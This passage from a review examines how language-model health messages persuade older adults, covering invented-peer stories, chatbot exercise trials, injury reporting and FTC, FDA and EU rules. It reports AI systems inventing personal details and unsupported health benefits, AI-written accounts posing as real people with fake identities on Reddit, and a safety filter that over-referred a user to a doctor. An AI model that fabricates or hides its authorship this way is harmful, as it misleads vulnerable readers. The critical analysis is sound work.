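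Asking a model for a new personal message every day also makes it more likely to make things up. A model can write a few accurate messages about Ruth's knee, gardening and morning tea, but by the third week it must repeat itself, ask her something new or invent a detail. A developer can reduce this risk by varying the suggested exercises instead of the claims about Ruth, and by sending nothing on days when there is nothing new to tell her.

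## Invented peers and personal details as means of persuasion

A model that has nothing new to say about an older reader can tell them a story about someone else. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) had a model write short first-person stories in which an invented older person struggles with a health habit and finds a small trick that helps. Older readers found the stories more relevant when the narrator shared their difficulties, but the researchers did not ask whether readers intended to change anything.

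Stories about invented peers are meant to increase self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do something. According to the psychologist Albert Bandura, people gain this belief partly by watching others succeed, especially others who resemble them. It is hard to find a real person with the same bad knee, lost routine and reasons for walking as the recipient, but an AI model can invent one in seconds.

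### A peer made to measure

The participants were 31 people aged 61 to 82 in an American college town. Twenty-five were women, 25 had at least a bachelor's degree, and 20 had never used a language model. Each named a health habit they found hard, then explained how far they had got with it, what stood in the way and why it mattered to them.

GPT-4o mini turned these answers into a story in three steps. It first classified the kind of help the person needed, such as getting started or recovering after a lapse. It then picked a strategy from a library of 36 that the researchers drew from the literature, or generated one that fit better. Finally, it wrote 300 to 375 words with an everyday struggle, a turning point based on the strategy, and partial progress. In the paper's example, the story for someone who can't keep up a walking habit has a narrator who discovers the "two-day rule", which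 usually means never skipping two days in a row.

Each participant read two of these personalised stories and two fixed ones, which were the same for everyone. One story of each kind used gentle, self-deprecating humour. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Fixed, plain | Fixed, humorous | Personalised, plain | Personalised, humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could empathise with the narrator | 6.26 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.39 |
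| Understood the narrator's feelings | 6.52 | 6.52 | 6.71 | 6.32 |
| Could relate to the experiences | 6.10 | 6.13 | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Relevant to my life | 5.77 | 5.97 | 6.65 | 6.26 |
| Felt authentic | 6.42 | 6.42 | 6.71 | 6.35 |

Personalisation raised relevance by 0.58 points and relatability by 0.40, but had no reliable effect on empathy. When asked to pick the story whose narrator they empathised with most, 22 of the 31 participants picked a personalised one, but that result is no longer significant after correction for the five such choices they made. The fixed stories also left little room for improvement, since more than half of all ratings were 7.

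Even the gain in relevance may only reflect the subject of the stories. Both fixed stories were about eating habits, so a woman who wanted to start walking again compared a story about walking with two about food. She would probably have found any story about walking more relevant. A fairer comparison would use a fixed story on the same subject.

Humour made no significant difference to any rating, although independent raters confirmed that the humorous stories were funnier. One participant enjoyed the jokes in the first story but had tired of the style by the end and called the stories "formulaic". Personalisation seemed to matter more to people who were less fond of humour, but everyone in the study liked humour at least moderately.

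One reader came closest to expressing an intention, saying that the two-day rule "might help me". Another reader, whose story suggested checking a bicycle's tyre pressure, said this was "too small of a step for me".

### If readers find out about George

Quan and colleagues presented the stories as posts by older adults in online communities and did not disclose that a model had written or personalised them. One participant called George's story "the most genuine and the most realistic". Eight of the 29 people whose comments the team could analyse recognised the personalisation, which is different from realising that George was invented. One of the eight said that the story "used my own personal information".

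Whether George was real matters because his success is meant to show that the trick can work. One real man's experience would be weak evidence of that, but if George was invented, his progress is no evidence at all, since it was included only because the prompt required it.

A blood-pressure programme in Vietnam used real people instead. According to *Culturally adaptive storytelling intervention versus didactic intervention to improve hypertension control*, the team held discussions with 36 patients who had their blood pressure under control, then filmed five who told compelling stories. Viewers didn't hear from anyone who had tried and failed, which also makes the advice look more effective than it is, but the five patients had really done what they described.

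Nobody has tested how older readers react when they learn that a peer like George is made up. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), readers learned that AI had generated the stories they were given about a public issue. Many said this changed nothing, while others found the stories less credible. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes several studies in which readers trusted a human author less after learning that AI had contributed to the text. Readers would probably react worse to George, because no real person had the experience attributed to him.

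In a four-month field experiment, researchers from the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments on the discussion website Reddit, in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The Decoder reports that the accounts used fake identities and personal stories, and that comments personalised to the user succeeded in changing minds 18% of the time. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that one account posed as a trauma victim, and criticises the study for not accounting for other bots or deleted posts. After the experiment was revealed, a researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A health forum could have the same problem. If Ruth learned that George was invented, she might also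 doubt the real woman who posts about her knee.

In an experiment with 160 people, readers who learned that a supposedly true story was a deliberate deception thought worse of its author but kept the beliefs it had given them. People who discover that a health message used invented peers could therefore lose trust in the sender but still believe any bad advice in the message.

### A robot, a sore knee and a former job

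Facts about the reader can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-3.5 the role of a robot that fetches a reluctant patient for physiotherapy. The fictional patient had four fixed lines, saying in turn that they were not in the mood, were still not up for it, had a painful knee, and seemed to be coming down with flu.

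The team varied the details and instructions in the prompt. One version added that the patient was 85 and had worked as an administrative assistant. Another added the time of day and a long paragraph on the benefits of physiotherapy. In others, the team told the model to be expressive, assertive or both. The abstract gives the number of dialogues as 13, but the article lists 14.

Twenty-seven Swiss observers, whose average age was 36 and the oldest of whom was 61, then rated each message in five of the dialogues. They rated persuasiveness by how far they agreed with the statement "If I were in this position, I would have been convinced by the robot". No patient took part, nobody had to attend a session, and the observers didn't know the fictional patient's age.

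Vonschallen and colleagues report that giving the robot the patient's age and former job made it slightly more persuasive (standardised effect 0.12), because it came across as more assertive and expressive. Adding a paragraph about the benefits had an effect of 0.05, which could be due to chance. The model could already describe the benefits and did so in almost every dialogue, so the extra paragraph added little. An assertive and expressive personality had the largest effect, at 0.29.

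The evidence for a contrast between personal details and benefits is weak, however. The paper reports no test of the difference between 0.12 and 0.05. It is also inconsistent about which dialogues the observers rated. The text identifies the dialogue with personal details as number 7 and the one with the benefits as number 10, but the list of prompts reverses the numbers. This may be only a writing error, but if the analysis contains the same mix-up, the two findings would be swapped.

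In one dialogue, the model mentioned "playing with grandchildren", although the prompt mentioned no grandchildren. In another, it warned that skipping the session might set back the patient's progress, although it had no information that the patient had made any. In most dialogues, it suggested that an adjusted session might help the painful knee. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that they had given the model no information to support this and that the advice might have caused harm. In every dialogue, the model stopped persuading once the patient mentioned flu.

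A former job doesn't affect which exercises suit a patient, unlike a diagnosis or a recent fall. A developer can check whether a detail is relevant by deleting it and asking whether the advice should change. If a patient would get the same exercise without the mention of her career, her career is included only to persuade her. That may be harmless when the exercise suits her, but no one should treat the mention as evidence that it does.

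Personal details may also persuade less than people fear. Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that customised political messages persuaded people much more than a single generic one.

### Arguing with 130 people about a trolley

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model changed older people's minds, using two well-known moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man.

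The participants were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. They rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it. The participants read the argument aloud and answered again. The team had generated the arguments beforehand with GPT-4o, so everyone who gave the same kind of answer got the same argument.

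The table shows how many crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

| | Aged 19 to 28 | Aged 65 to 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23.2% | 39.2% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32.1% | 40.5% |

The age difference in reversals was not quite significant (p = 0.08), but older adults shifted their ratings significantly further than the students did in the switch dilemma. This result is more surprising because the older adults had been more confident in their first answers, and less confident people were generally more likely to reverse in that dilemma.

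Cognitive functioning was linked to reversing a judgement only in the footbridge dilemma. Older adults who reversed their judgement scored lower on nine of ten subtests of an intelligence test. Across all 130 participants, after adjusting for age, each IQ point lower raised the odds of reversal by about 6%, so a 15-point difference would multiply them by roughly 2.5. The older group's average IQ was 116, well above the norm of 100, so the study provides little evidence about people with serious cognitive problems.

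Some of the reversals may have had little to do with AI. Tamura and colleagues had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, and no group that answered twice without hearing any arguments. If someone first chose 3 or 4, a move of only one point could count as a reversal. Reading an argument aloud in front of an experimenter may also create some pressure to agree with it. A reversal is not necessarily a mistake either, because the puzzles have no agreed answer and it is reasonable to reconsider after a good argument.

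### Persuaded without trusting

Tamura's participants also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in AI. Neither their scores nor previous use of a language model predicted whether they reversed, although only nine of the 74 older adults had used one before. The result on trust is also uncertain, because the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a moderate effect and participants answered the questionnaire after ChatGPT had argued with them, which could have changed their opinion of it.

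Other experiments point the same way, though. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 British adults advice on everyday problems, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI and, when the advice was unselfish, more trustworthy. Yet the advice changed their answers just as much when it was attributed to AI.

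In a second experiment with 490 people, Landes and colleagues first showed participants samples of a chatbot's advice. One version gave useful answers, while the other told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the second version as terrible. Both versions then gave the same advice about a dilemma and were equally persuasive. In a third experiment, adding good reasons to a recommendation made it no more persuasive, but adding absurd reasons could make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues think people check each answer for obvious faults and accept it if it seems good enough.

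Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports that people who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily swayed by ChatGPT, while trust in AI was unrelated to how easily they were swayed. In an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), described in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, people underestimated how much the chatbot had influenced them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels did not reduce persuasion, even though 94.6% of participants believed them.

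Evidence is mixed on whether labelling a text as AI-written makes it less persuasive. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), many studies found AI-labelled texts less persuasive than the same texts under a human name, but in some experiments the label made little difference when messages were matched to the reader's personality. If that holds more widely, personalisation could make AI labels, one of the few warnings readers get, less effective.

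This means that distrusting AI does little to protect people from being persuaded by its health messages. An older man may say that he doesn't believe anything AI writes, yet still finish a message thinking that squats will fix his knee. But participants in these experiments had to read the advice, whereas at home he can delete a message unread. Credibility may therefore affect whether he opens the next message more than whether he resists this one.

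### From trolleys to knees

The reversal rates for moral judgements about pushing a stranger off a bridge don't predict how many older people would follow a chatbot's bad health advice. Changing a moral judgement takes no effort, whereas exercise takes effort every day. Health advice can also be wrong in a way that a moral opinion can't, and people who follow bad exercise advice will eventually see some evidence of the error, such as a sore knee.

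The findings on confidence and difficulty probably transfer better. In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision hard were more likely to reverse it. Ruth knows whether she gardened yesterday, but she is much less sure whether exercise will cure her knee. A fluent argument is therefore more likely to persuade when it overstates a benefit than when it assumes the reader has done some activity.

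### Sound and unsound advice in the same story

The case for personal stories is that people often know what would be good for them but can't see how to begin, and a story can help by making sound advice feel possible. Someone who has dropped a walking routine may get more from a narrator who restarted one than from another reminder that walking is healthy.

A story persuades in the same way when the advice is bad. Quan and colleagues warn that a relatable peer may lend authority to a strategy that doesn't suit the reader. Their library reduces this risk, but the prompt also let the model generate its own strategies.

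A story can make an overstated benefit harder to catch. Suppose a narrator called Joan (invented, like Ruth) writes: "I stood up from my chair ten times before my tea every day, and in two weeks my knee stopped hurting." This implies the same promise to Ruth as the message that told her the pain would be gone. A reviewer can check a general claim against the research, but Joan describes only her own knee, and one woman's knee might well have stopped hurting.

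Developers could avoid most of this by having the model choose from a collection of real patients' stories instead of writing new ones. The stories would match each reader less closely, and someone would have to collect them and get permission to use them. Developers could also label invented stories as fiction, for example by starting with "Imagine a woman of 75 with a sore knee". The label might weaken a story's effect less than expected, because in the experiment with 160 readers, the story changed people's beliefs even when the researchers presented it as fiction. For the same reason, a label wouldn't make Joan's claim about her knee safe.

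The subject of the story therefore matters more than who tells it. A peer, real or openly imaginary, can show Ruth how to fit an exercise into her morning, and she can find out within a day or two whether the idea suits her. But it takes trials with hundreds of people to test whether the exercise will ease her pain, so Joan's story shouldn't be used to answer that question.

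## Whether older people change what they do

Few researchers have checked what older people do after a language model advises them. In the trial that comes closest, hospital patients who learned about osteoporosis from a chatbot knew slightly more than patients taught by nurses, but they did not report exercising more over the next six months. At least one scripted chatbot has clearly succeeded in persuading people over 65 to get vaccinated. Very few of these studies counted falls or injuries, so it is not very reassuring that they reported little harm.

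### Osteoporosis lessons on a hospital ward

Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called OPBot with patients who had osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, at a hospital in southern China (*Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*). Adults of any age could take part, but the average age was 68.6 in the chatbot group and 72.6 in the comparison group.

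The team randomly assigned 50 patients to each group. One group used OPBot on their own phones to read lessons, take a quiz and ask questions, in hospital and after they went home. The other group got a talk from a nurse and a handbook. OPBot was designed to teach, not to comment on a person's day, so the trial is a better test of health education from a model than of daily personal messages.

Before the lessons, the median knowledge scores were 55 in the OPBot group and 53 in the group without it. When the patients left hospital about five days later, the scores were 80 and 75. Huang and colleagues warn that OPBot's quiz drew on the questionnaire used to measure knowledge, so some patients may have recognised the questions.

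In phone calls one, three and six months after discharge, patients reported how regularly they took calcium supplements, ate calcium-rich food, spent time in the sun and exercised. The groups did not differ significantly in exercise, sunlight or total score. The chatbot group's odds of reporting more exercise were 1.20 times those of the comparison group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 3.42, so the trial can't rule out a large increase or a large decrease in exercise.

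The questions were also crude, because patients chose between "none", "sometimes" and "always". Someone who went from one walk a week to three might have answered "sometimes" throughout. Patients asked OPBot only 85 questions in total, fewer than two each, though they may have spent longer on the lessons.

The best hint of a benefit was in how regularly people took supplements. In the comparison group, the odds of taking them more regularly were multiplied by 0.75 with each unit of time. The OPBot group's factor was 1.49 times as large, or about 1.12, so their habit held steady or grew slightly. OPBot may have kept the habit from fading, much as the most empathetic coach seemed to do for younger people's intentions. But the OPBot group also started from a lower estimated level, so part of the difference could be catching up. Huang and colleagues chose supplements as the main habit, so the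 result was exempt from a correction for multiple tests, but they write in their discussion that it was not significant after correction.

If OPBot patients exercised only as much as the others, that could still count as a success, because nurses spent a median of 5 minutes on each OPBot patient and 23 minutes on each of the others. But the trial was too small to show that the two methods worked equally well. The recorded minutes also don't seem to include the time two staff members spent checking OPBot's activity each day.

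The final analysis left out 12 of the 100 patients, five from the OPBot group and seven from the comparison group. Most had missed the second knowledge test or could not be reached. Two in the comparison group had died, but this is not useful evidence about OPBot, because two deaths would both occur in the same group half the time by chance.

### An exercise app with and without its coach

The field study in *Bloom* measured activity better, because all 54 participants wore an Apple Watch. But they were aged 19 to 68, with an average of 43, so very few can have been over 65.

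For four weeks, 28 people used an exercise app with weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as they completed their plans. Another 26 used the same app with Beebo, a cartoon bee run by a language model. Beebo talked with them about their goals, changed the plan when it rained and wrote the reminders.

Across both groups, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study. The increase was about 690 steps smaller with Beebo than without it, but the margin of error was around 850 steps either way, so the language model made no detectable difference to step counts. The share of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose more with Beebo, partly because that group started lower.

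| Change over the study | With Beebo | Without Beebo |
|---|---|---|
| Share active for 150 minutes a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |
| Belief that one's current activity is good for one's health (1 to 5) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity (1 to 5) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Enjoyment of activity (1 to 5) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in being able to exercise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ease of using the app (0 to 100) | −11.6 | −4.7 |

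The Stanford University team did not run statistical tests on the survey answers, so the differences in attitude could be due to chance. The team suggests that language models may change people's beliefs first and their activity later, but four weeks is too short to tell whether this happens.

The results also allow a less hopeful explanation. Someone who comes to believe that she is already doing enough has less reason to do more. One participant learned to count digging in the garden as exercise, which is correct and probably encouraging. But another complained that the AI "was talking me out of doing the work". Being satisfied with her current activity may be a good result for a 75-year-old who walks every day and wants to stay as she is, but it would be a bad one for someone who hardly leaves her chair.

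The rise in steps is weak evidence even for the app without Beebo, because the study had no group without an app to help rule out other causes. Participants received $126 to $250 and had regular contact with researchers. The study took place in May and June, after a baseline period that reached back into late winter, when many people walk less.

Beebo's users spent more than five times as long in the app as the others did, but they did not measurably move more. A company could easily present the extra time in the app as proof that its coach works.

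### Two scripted chatbots in Hong Kong

*Chatbot-Delivered Stage of Change–Tailored Web-Based Intervention to Promote Physical Activity* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a trial in Hong Kong with 278 people aged 65 and over who do less than 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. Bloom lacked such participants. Every week for 12 weeks, a chatbot on WhatsApp would ask half of them about their activity and intentions, then use their answers to place them in one of the five stages of the Transtheoretical Model, which MHC-Coach also used.

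The chatbot sends different content depending on the person's stage. A person with no plans to exercise more gets a video in which a sports scientist explains why activity matters. Someone considering it hears from real older people who exercise regularly. Someone ready to start chooses an activity, such as tai chi or brisk walking, and receives a demonstration. The other half of the participants also use the chatbot, but it sends them a general video each week without asking about their stage.

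This chatbot mostly follows a script. The team prepares the videos in advance, and the software answers people's own questions from a "knowledge graph", a network that links what users write to suitable information and grows with use. Liang and colleagues write that the conversations are not merely rule-based, but they don't name a language model. A good result would support matching content to a person's stage, but it wouldn't show that text written by a model works or that a chatbot works better than a leaflet.

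The main outcome is how many people reach the recommended level of activity six months after the sessions end, measured by a questionnaire and a motion sensor. The team planned the trial to detect a difference between 10% and 25%, so it could easily miss a smaller one. They expected to finish collecting data in February 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar, completed trial from the same centre, this time on vaccination against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection. The trial recruited 374 people aged 65 and over who had never had the vaccine. Half got videos matched to their stage and immediate answers to their questions. The others got a standard video, also from a chatbot, and staff answered their questions later.

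A year after the sessions ended, 29.4% of the first group had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of the second. Everyone counted as vaccinated had sent in a receipt. That is one extra vaccination for about every nine people who got the tailored version, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 48 people. The trial can't separate the effect of the matched videos from that of the quick answers.

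This is much firmer evidence than asking people about their exercise habits by phone, and it shows that a chatbot can affect what older people do. But the chatbot's messages came from a database of prepared answers, not a language model. The software matched keywords in each question to an answer, and the database covered all but nine of the 164 questions that participants in the tailored group asked. On a narrow subject, a library of checked answers may do most of what a language model would, with much less risk of inventing a benefit.

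Getting people to exercise is a harder test than getting them vaccinated. The vaccine is free for this age group in Hong Kong and takes one appointment, and the chatbot told people who were ready to have it where to go. On average, people in the tailored group completed only 1.6 of the four sessions. That may be enough to get someone to visit a clinic once, but it seems unlikely to keep them walking regularly all winter. Only about 9% of the participants were 75 or older, so the trial also provides little evidence about the oldest people.

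### Three sets of step counts

Silacci and colleagues found 13 studies of language models for physical activity in a search up to April 2026. Only three measured activity objectively, and only two followed people over a sustained period. They note that this research has largely overlooked older adults.

Bloom is one of the three, and another is a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues of 66 adults aged 18 to 65. People with a humorous chatbot took more steps than those with a serious one or those in a comparison group, while the serious chatbot made no difference. The same may not hold for older people, because humour did not improve the ratings of the stories about invented peers.

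The third is Silacci's own six-month trial of 280 people with an average age of 21. Some had a human exercise partner and others had one simulated by a language model. Although participants reported a stronger working relationship with the AI partners, those with human partners took more steps than those whose AI partner appeared as a cyborg. Having a partner did not raise activity overall compared with the control group, and 54% of participants dropped out.

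*Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models* found nine studies of these chatbots in the care of older people more broadly. None reported how effective a chatbot was in full operation. Huang's trial partly fills that gap, although it also included younger adults.

Researchers have tried earlier kinds of chatbot with older people far more often. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 78 studies of conversational programs, found in searches up to June 2024. About half of the publications were about robots or animated characters, and most of the rest used voice assistants or simple chatbots. Of the 36 studies that reported effects on health, 26 found positive effects, eight found none and two found negative effects.

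That count includes better mood and less loneliness as well as changes in behaviour, and only four studies found that people walked more. Sixty-five of the 78 studies had fewer than 50 older participants, and only five based their results on more than two months of observation. In one of these five, by Bickmore and colleagues, older people with a conversational coach walked more at first, but the gain was no longer significant at 12 months. An and colleagues suggest that the novelty may have worn off.

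Older people's acceptance of these programs was low in 11 of the 15 studies that assessed it. Some preferred a human helper or technology they already knew. Others thought such a program was for people frailer than themselves and did not want to look as if they needed one. Misunderstandings in conversation also put off older people more than younger adults. Misunderstandings are probably less common with language models than with the older programs, so they may now be less of an obstacle, but embarrassment about seeming to need such a program could remain.

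The low acceptance is compatible with the positive effects, because people who agree to use a program for weeks are likely to be those who mind it least. A trial can therefore succeed with its volunteers but provide little evidence about how the program would affect people who refused it.

Evidence from adults in general is also mixed. *Natural Language Processing Chatbot–Based Interventions for Improvement of Diet, Physical Activity* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven randomised trials, published from 2013 to 2022, of chatbots that let people write or speak freely. Four measured physical activity, and two of those found an improvement. One of the two lost nearly half of its 958 participants. The other lasted four weeks and had 42 participants with an average age of 62.

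Activity trackers, which are simpler, have a better record. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications* pooled trials in people aged 60 and over who had a health condition. Across six trials, those with activity trackers were walking about 1,840 more steps a day at 12 months than those with little or no support. The certainty of this evidence was moderate.

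If an older adult starts walking more after getting a tracker and daily messages from a coach that comments on its data, the tracker alone may have caused the change. To find out what the messages add, researchers need a comparison group that wears the same tracker and gets either no messages or plain ones.

### Falls, pain and people who stop replying

Reports of older people hurt by a language model's exercise advice are hard to find, but so are studies that looked for such injuries. The absence of reported injuries in a trial provides some reassurance only if the researchers asked about them.

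Only one of the seven trials in Chen's review reported on adverse events, the medical term for harm or illness during a study. That was the four-week trial with 42 people, and it had no adverse events. Even this result rules out less than one might think. If each person has a chance *p* of being injured, the chance that all *n* people escape injury is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

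p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 42 people, the limit *p* is 6.9%, or about one person in 14. Only two of the trial's three groups used a chatbot. If the groups were the same size, 28 people used one, and the limit rises to about 10%. A limit can't be calculated for the other six trials, because nobody can tell whether there were no injuries or they weren't recorded.

Huang's patients had fragile bones, but the trial's outcomes did not include falls or fractures. A nurse and a case manager checked OPBot's answers and rated 76 of the 85 as highly reliable and one as unreliable. These ratings are useful, but they don't show what patients did with the answers. Bloom's safety filter caught at least 96% of the harmful replies in a set of test conversations, which also doesn't show what people did with the advice they received. The filter also annoyed a participant who was told to see a doctor whenever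 she mentioned feeling unwell.

Participants in Liang and colleagues' Hong Kong trial can report injuries on WhatsApp or through a hotline. But someone who falls may tell a relative and not think to report it to the trial. The trial also excludes anyone whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggest that exercise might be risky for them. A low injury count would therefore be weak evidence about the risk to the people most likely to get hurt.

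The problem goes beyond exercise. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* reviewed 38 studies of language-model chatbots for heart and metabolic conditions. Relatively few of these studies gave details of the chatbot's safety rules or of how it would pass a worrying case to a person.

Researchers who test exercise programs without chatbots have shown that they can count injuries. *Effectiveness of mobile health interventions on physical activity management*, a review of phone-based programs for frail older people, gives safety findings from nine of its 14 studies. Five had no adverse events. Others recorded falls, a fracture, sore knees, a sore foot and dizziness, though the researchers judged that the fracture and one of the falls were unrelated to the program. In another study, people in the program fell less often than the comparison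 group over six months.

Larger trials are also mostly reassuring. *Effectiveness of Mobile Health Application-Based Interventions for Fall Prevention* reports that 0.6% of participants in the Safe Step trial fell during an exercise session, and none were injured. StandingTall, a two-year home programme, had no serious adverse events from training among more than 250 people. By the formula above, this puts the risk of a serious event below about 1.2%. These figures don't apply to a language model that suggests exercises nobody has checked.

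A study needs a comparison group to show whether a chatbot's advice causes falls, because many older people fall anyway. In the Safe Step trial, more than half of each group fell. If a woman falls a week after a chatbot tells her to practise standing on one leg, the exercise may have caused the fall, or it may have been unrelated. The groups also need to answer the same questions equally often, so that their fall counts are comparable.

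Most trials report how many people dropped out, but rarely in a way that reveals harm. In the vaccination trial, researchers could not follow up 16.6% of the tailored group and 13.4% of the standard group, a small difference that could have many causes. If Ruth hurt her knee doing squats and stopped replying, researchers would probably list her as lost to follow-up, along with people who got bored or changed their phone number.

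Distress is even easier to miss. In one of the two studies in An's review that found negative effects, some people with dementia felt that the program constantly reminded them they were getting older, although they also thought it could make them more confident. In the other, an Amazon Echo caused arguments in families, for instance when an older person's conversations with it disturbed everyone else. Counting falls would not have revealed either problem. Researchers could catch more of these problems by phoning everyone in both groups once a month to ask about falls, pain and worry, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, who could also be asked why they stopped.

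## Rules on health claims, vulnerable users and disclosure

Few trials have counted the injuries that health messages might cause, but regulators can act on a misleading message before it injures anyone. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive marketing, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The European Union regulates AI through its AI Act. These rules cover overstated benefits fairly well, but they barely cover assumed feelings unless serious harm or a sale is involved.

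Three invented messages to Ruth, the 74-year-old with the bad knee, illustrate the difference:

- "Walking supports heart health."
- "This walk will prevent your next fall."
- "You must be feeling lonely today."

### Evidence before the claim

A company that markets a health product in the United States must have evidence for its claims before it makes them. FTC staff explain what counts as evidence in their 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*. The guide interprets the FTC Act but isn't law itself. It draws on more than 200 cases since 1998, some of them about health apps.

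The standard is "competent and reliable scientific evidence". For a health benefit, this generally means randomised controlled trials in people, with a result that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Customers' experiences are never enough, so an app couldn't support a claim with patient stories, whether real or invented.

The FTC judges an advertisement by what reasonable consumers take it to mean, whatever the company intended, so saying that an AI model wrote it would be a poor defence. Companies are also responsible for claims their advertisements imply. In one of the guide's examples, a company advertises an ointment called Arthricure with the claim that it "maintains joint health and mobility" and pictures of an elderly woman with a walker and later dancing. FTC staff think this probably implies that the ointment dramatically improves arthritis, even without the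 name Arthricure.

Staff don't accept public health recommendations as proof that a product works. For example, a medical institution's advice to keep mentally active doesn't show that a particular brain-training program improves memory. By the same logic, official advice to walk more doesn't show that a walking app works. Staff also consider the qualifiers "may" and "helps" too vague to make a poorly supported claim acceptable.

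It is less certain how much evidence a court would demand. *Misguided* (2024), a law firm's critique, argues that FTC staff have moved away from the flexible approach of their 1998 guide and are trying to require stronger evidence, after several courts rejected earlier attempts to do so. But a claim with no evidence would fail under either approach.

### Wellness app or medical device

The FDA considers whether a product is a medical device. By law, software is not a device if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition. *General Wellness* (2026), nonbinding guidance the FDA issued in January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion.

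An app can claim to improve fitness, sleep or general mobility without mentioning a disease. It can also mention a chronic disease, such as type 2 diabetes, if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle affects it. In that case, the claim must take the form "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease.

The FDA therefore expects the cautious wording that FTC staff consider too weak. The two positions are compatible because the words "may help" can keep an app out of device regulation without being evidence that it helps anyone. The FDA points out that being in the wellness category doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

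*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington, warns of a few ambiguities in the revised policy. In one apparent contradiction, the FDA's examples of acceptable claims mention migraine, anxiety and diabetes, but a later passage excludes products whose labelling or user interface refers to specific diseases. That passage follows a discussion of sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure, so it may apply only to them. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusion would cover an AI coach that comments on smartwatch data.

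The FDA's policy offers little protection against messages that assume activities the user never did. The agency acknowledges that software for recording exercise can be inaccurate, but considers it low-risk if it makes no claims about disease. On that reasoning, it would probably do little about an AI coach that reports a six-mile run that never happened, as Google's did.

### Manipulation and age in the EU

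Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The distortion must seriously weaken their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The Act also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

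A company can break these rules without intending to distort anyone's behaviour if its system has that effect. But it is unclear whether a model that exaggerates without being told to is using a "purposefully" deceptive technique. A regulator would have to identify a vulnerability that comes with age, such as failing memory, and show that the system exploited it, because old age alone does not prove a breach.

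The EU AI Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but did not reword the two older bans, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The new bans have applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

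Enforcement may be patchy. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to set up the authorities that supervise the market, but Data Protection Report wrote in July that most were not on track.

The disclosure duty in Article 50 has applied since that same date, as the law firm COBALT confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The amending law gives providers of older systems more time to mark the content those systems generate, but AKOS explains that this delay doesn't apply to the disclosure duty.

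A coaching chatbot clearly interacts with people. It is less clear whether a daily text that Ruth can't answer does, especially if a nurse approves and sends it. Someone with memory problems may also miss what is obvious to an observant person.

### Three messages under three sets of rules

The table gives the most plausible reading of the rules for each message.

| Message | FTC | FDA | EU AI Act |
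|---|---|---|---|
| "Walking supports heart health." | Acceptable with good evidence about walking | A wellness claim | Neither ban applies |
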